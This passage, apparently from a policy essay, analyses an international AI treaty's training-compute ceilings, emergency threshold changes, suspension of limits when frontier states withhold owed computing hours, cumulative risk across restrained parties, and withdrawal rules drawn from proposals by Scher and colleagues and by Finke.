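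Fast progress also makes the ceiling outdated. If training methods become three times as efficient in the year after signing, a run of 200 units will do what 600 would have done at signing. The ceiling would have to fall, perhaps quickly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body may change the training thresholds at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

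A similar emergency power would be useful here, but a frontier state could press the agency's head to lower the ceiling whenever a suspension began. The parties could require published technical reasons and a two-thirds vote to extend the change beyond 30 days. A frontier state might still delay the suspension by a month but could not use the emergency power to stop it permanently.

### Would suspension endanger everyone?

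The cap exists because a dangerous model puts other countries at risk even when the complaint used to justify training it is true. This raises the awkward question of why the treaty should limit restrained parties to 100 units if a run of 200 is safe, and why missing computing hours should entitle anyone to approach 200 if it is not.

The ordinary limit could include a safety margin. At 100 units, inspectors might have several months to detect a violation before it became dangerous, but at 200 they might have only weeks. The parties could accept a temporary loss of warning time in return for a credible remedy. Some limits might protect the frontier states' commercial lead more than they protect safety, and those would be the best to suspend.

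The risk still adds up across parties. After one successful claim, all 55 restrained parties could raise their limits to 112 if each had lost the same share. Many would be unable to use the extra allowance, but several might train larger models at once. The agency could cap the total extra computation and divide it among the parties, which would reduce the danger but also make each party's suspension less useful.

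Scher and colleagues would probably reject the idea of a safe range between 100 and 200. They think nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set their thresholds low. If they are right, no amount of extra training is an acceptable remedy. The staged procedure could keep its notice, expert finding and default rule, but the finding would release compensation and leave every training limit in force. So the objection still applies to suspension if the negotiators cannot agree on a range that is safe enough.

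### Could the losing side simply leave?

Any state can still withdraw, and the terms of withdrawal affect how much the procedure can achieve. Finke recommends four months' notice. Under that rule, a restrained party that wanted to train a dangerous model could lawfully leave soon after a full suspension would have begun. It would then have no ceiling on its training, so it would have little reason to lie about deliveries.

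The draft by Scher and colleagues makes withdrawal much harder, since a departing state must wait a year and give up its large chip clusters. This would make a false claim of non-performance more attractive, because the state could keep its chips and its membership. The more a treaty restricts withdrawal, the more it needs a reliable check on suspensions. Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement instead.

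A frontier state could give notice of withdrawal on the day the complaint arrived. Under Finke's four-month rule, the experts would still report about a month before the state left, and the parties could vote on the finding. The restrained party would know how many hours it was owed and could claim what was in the fund, but it would have no practical way to collect the rest.
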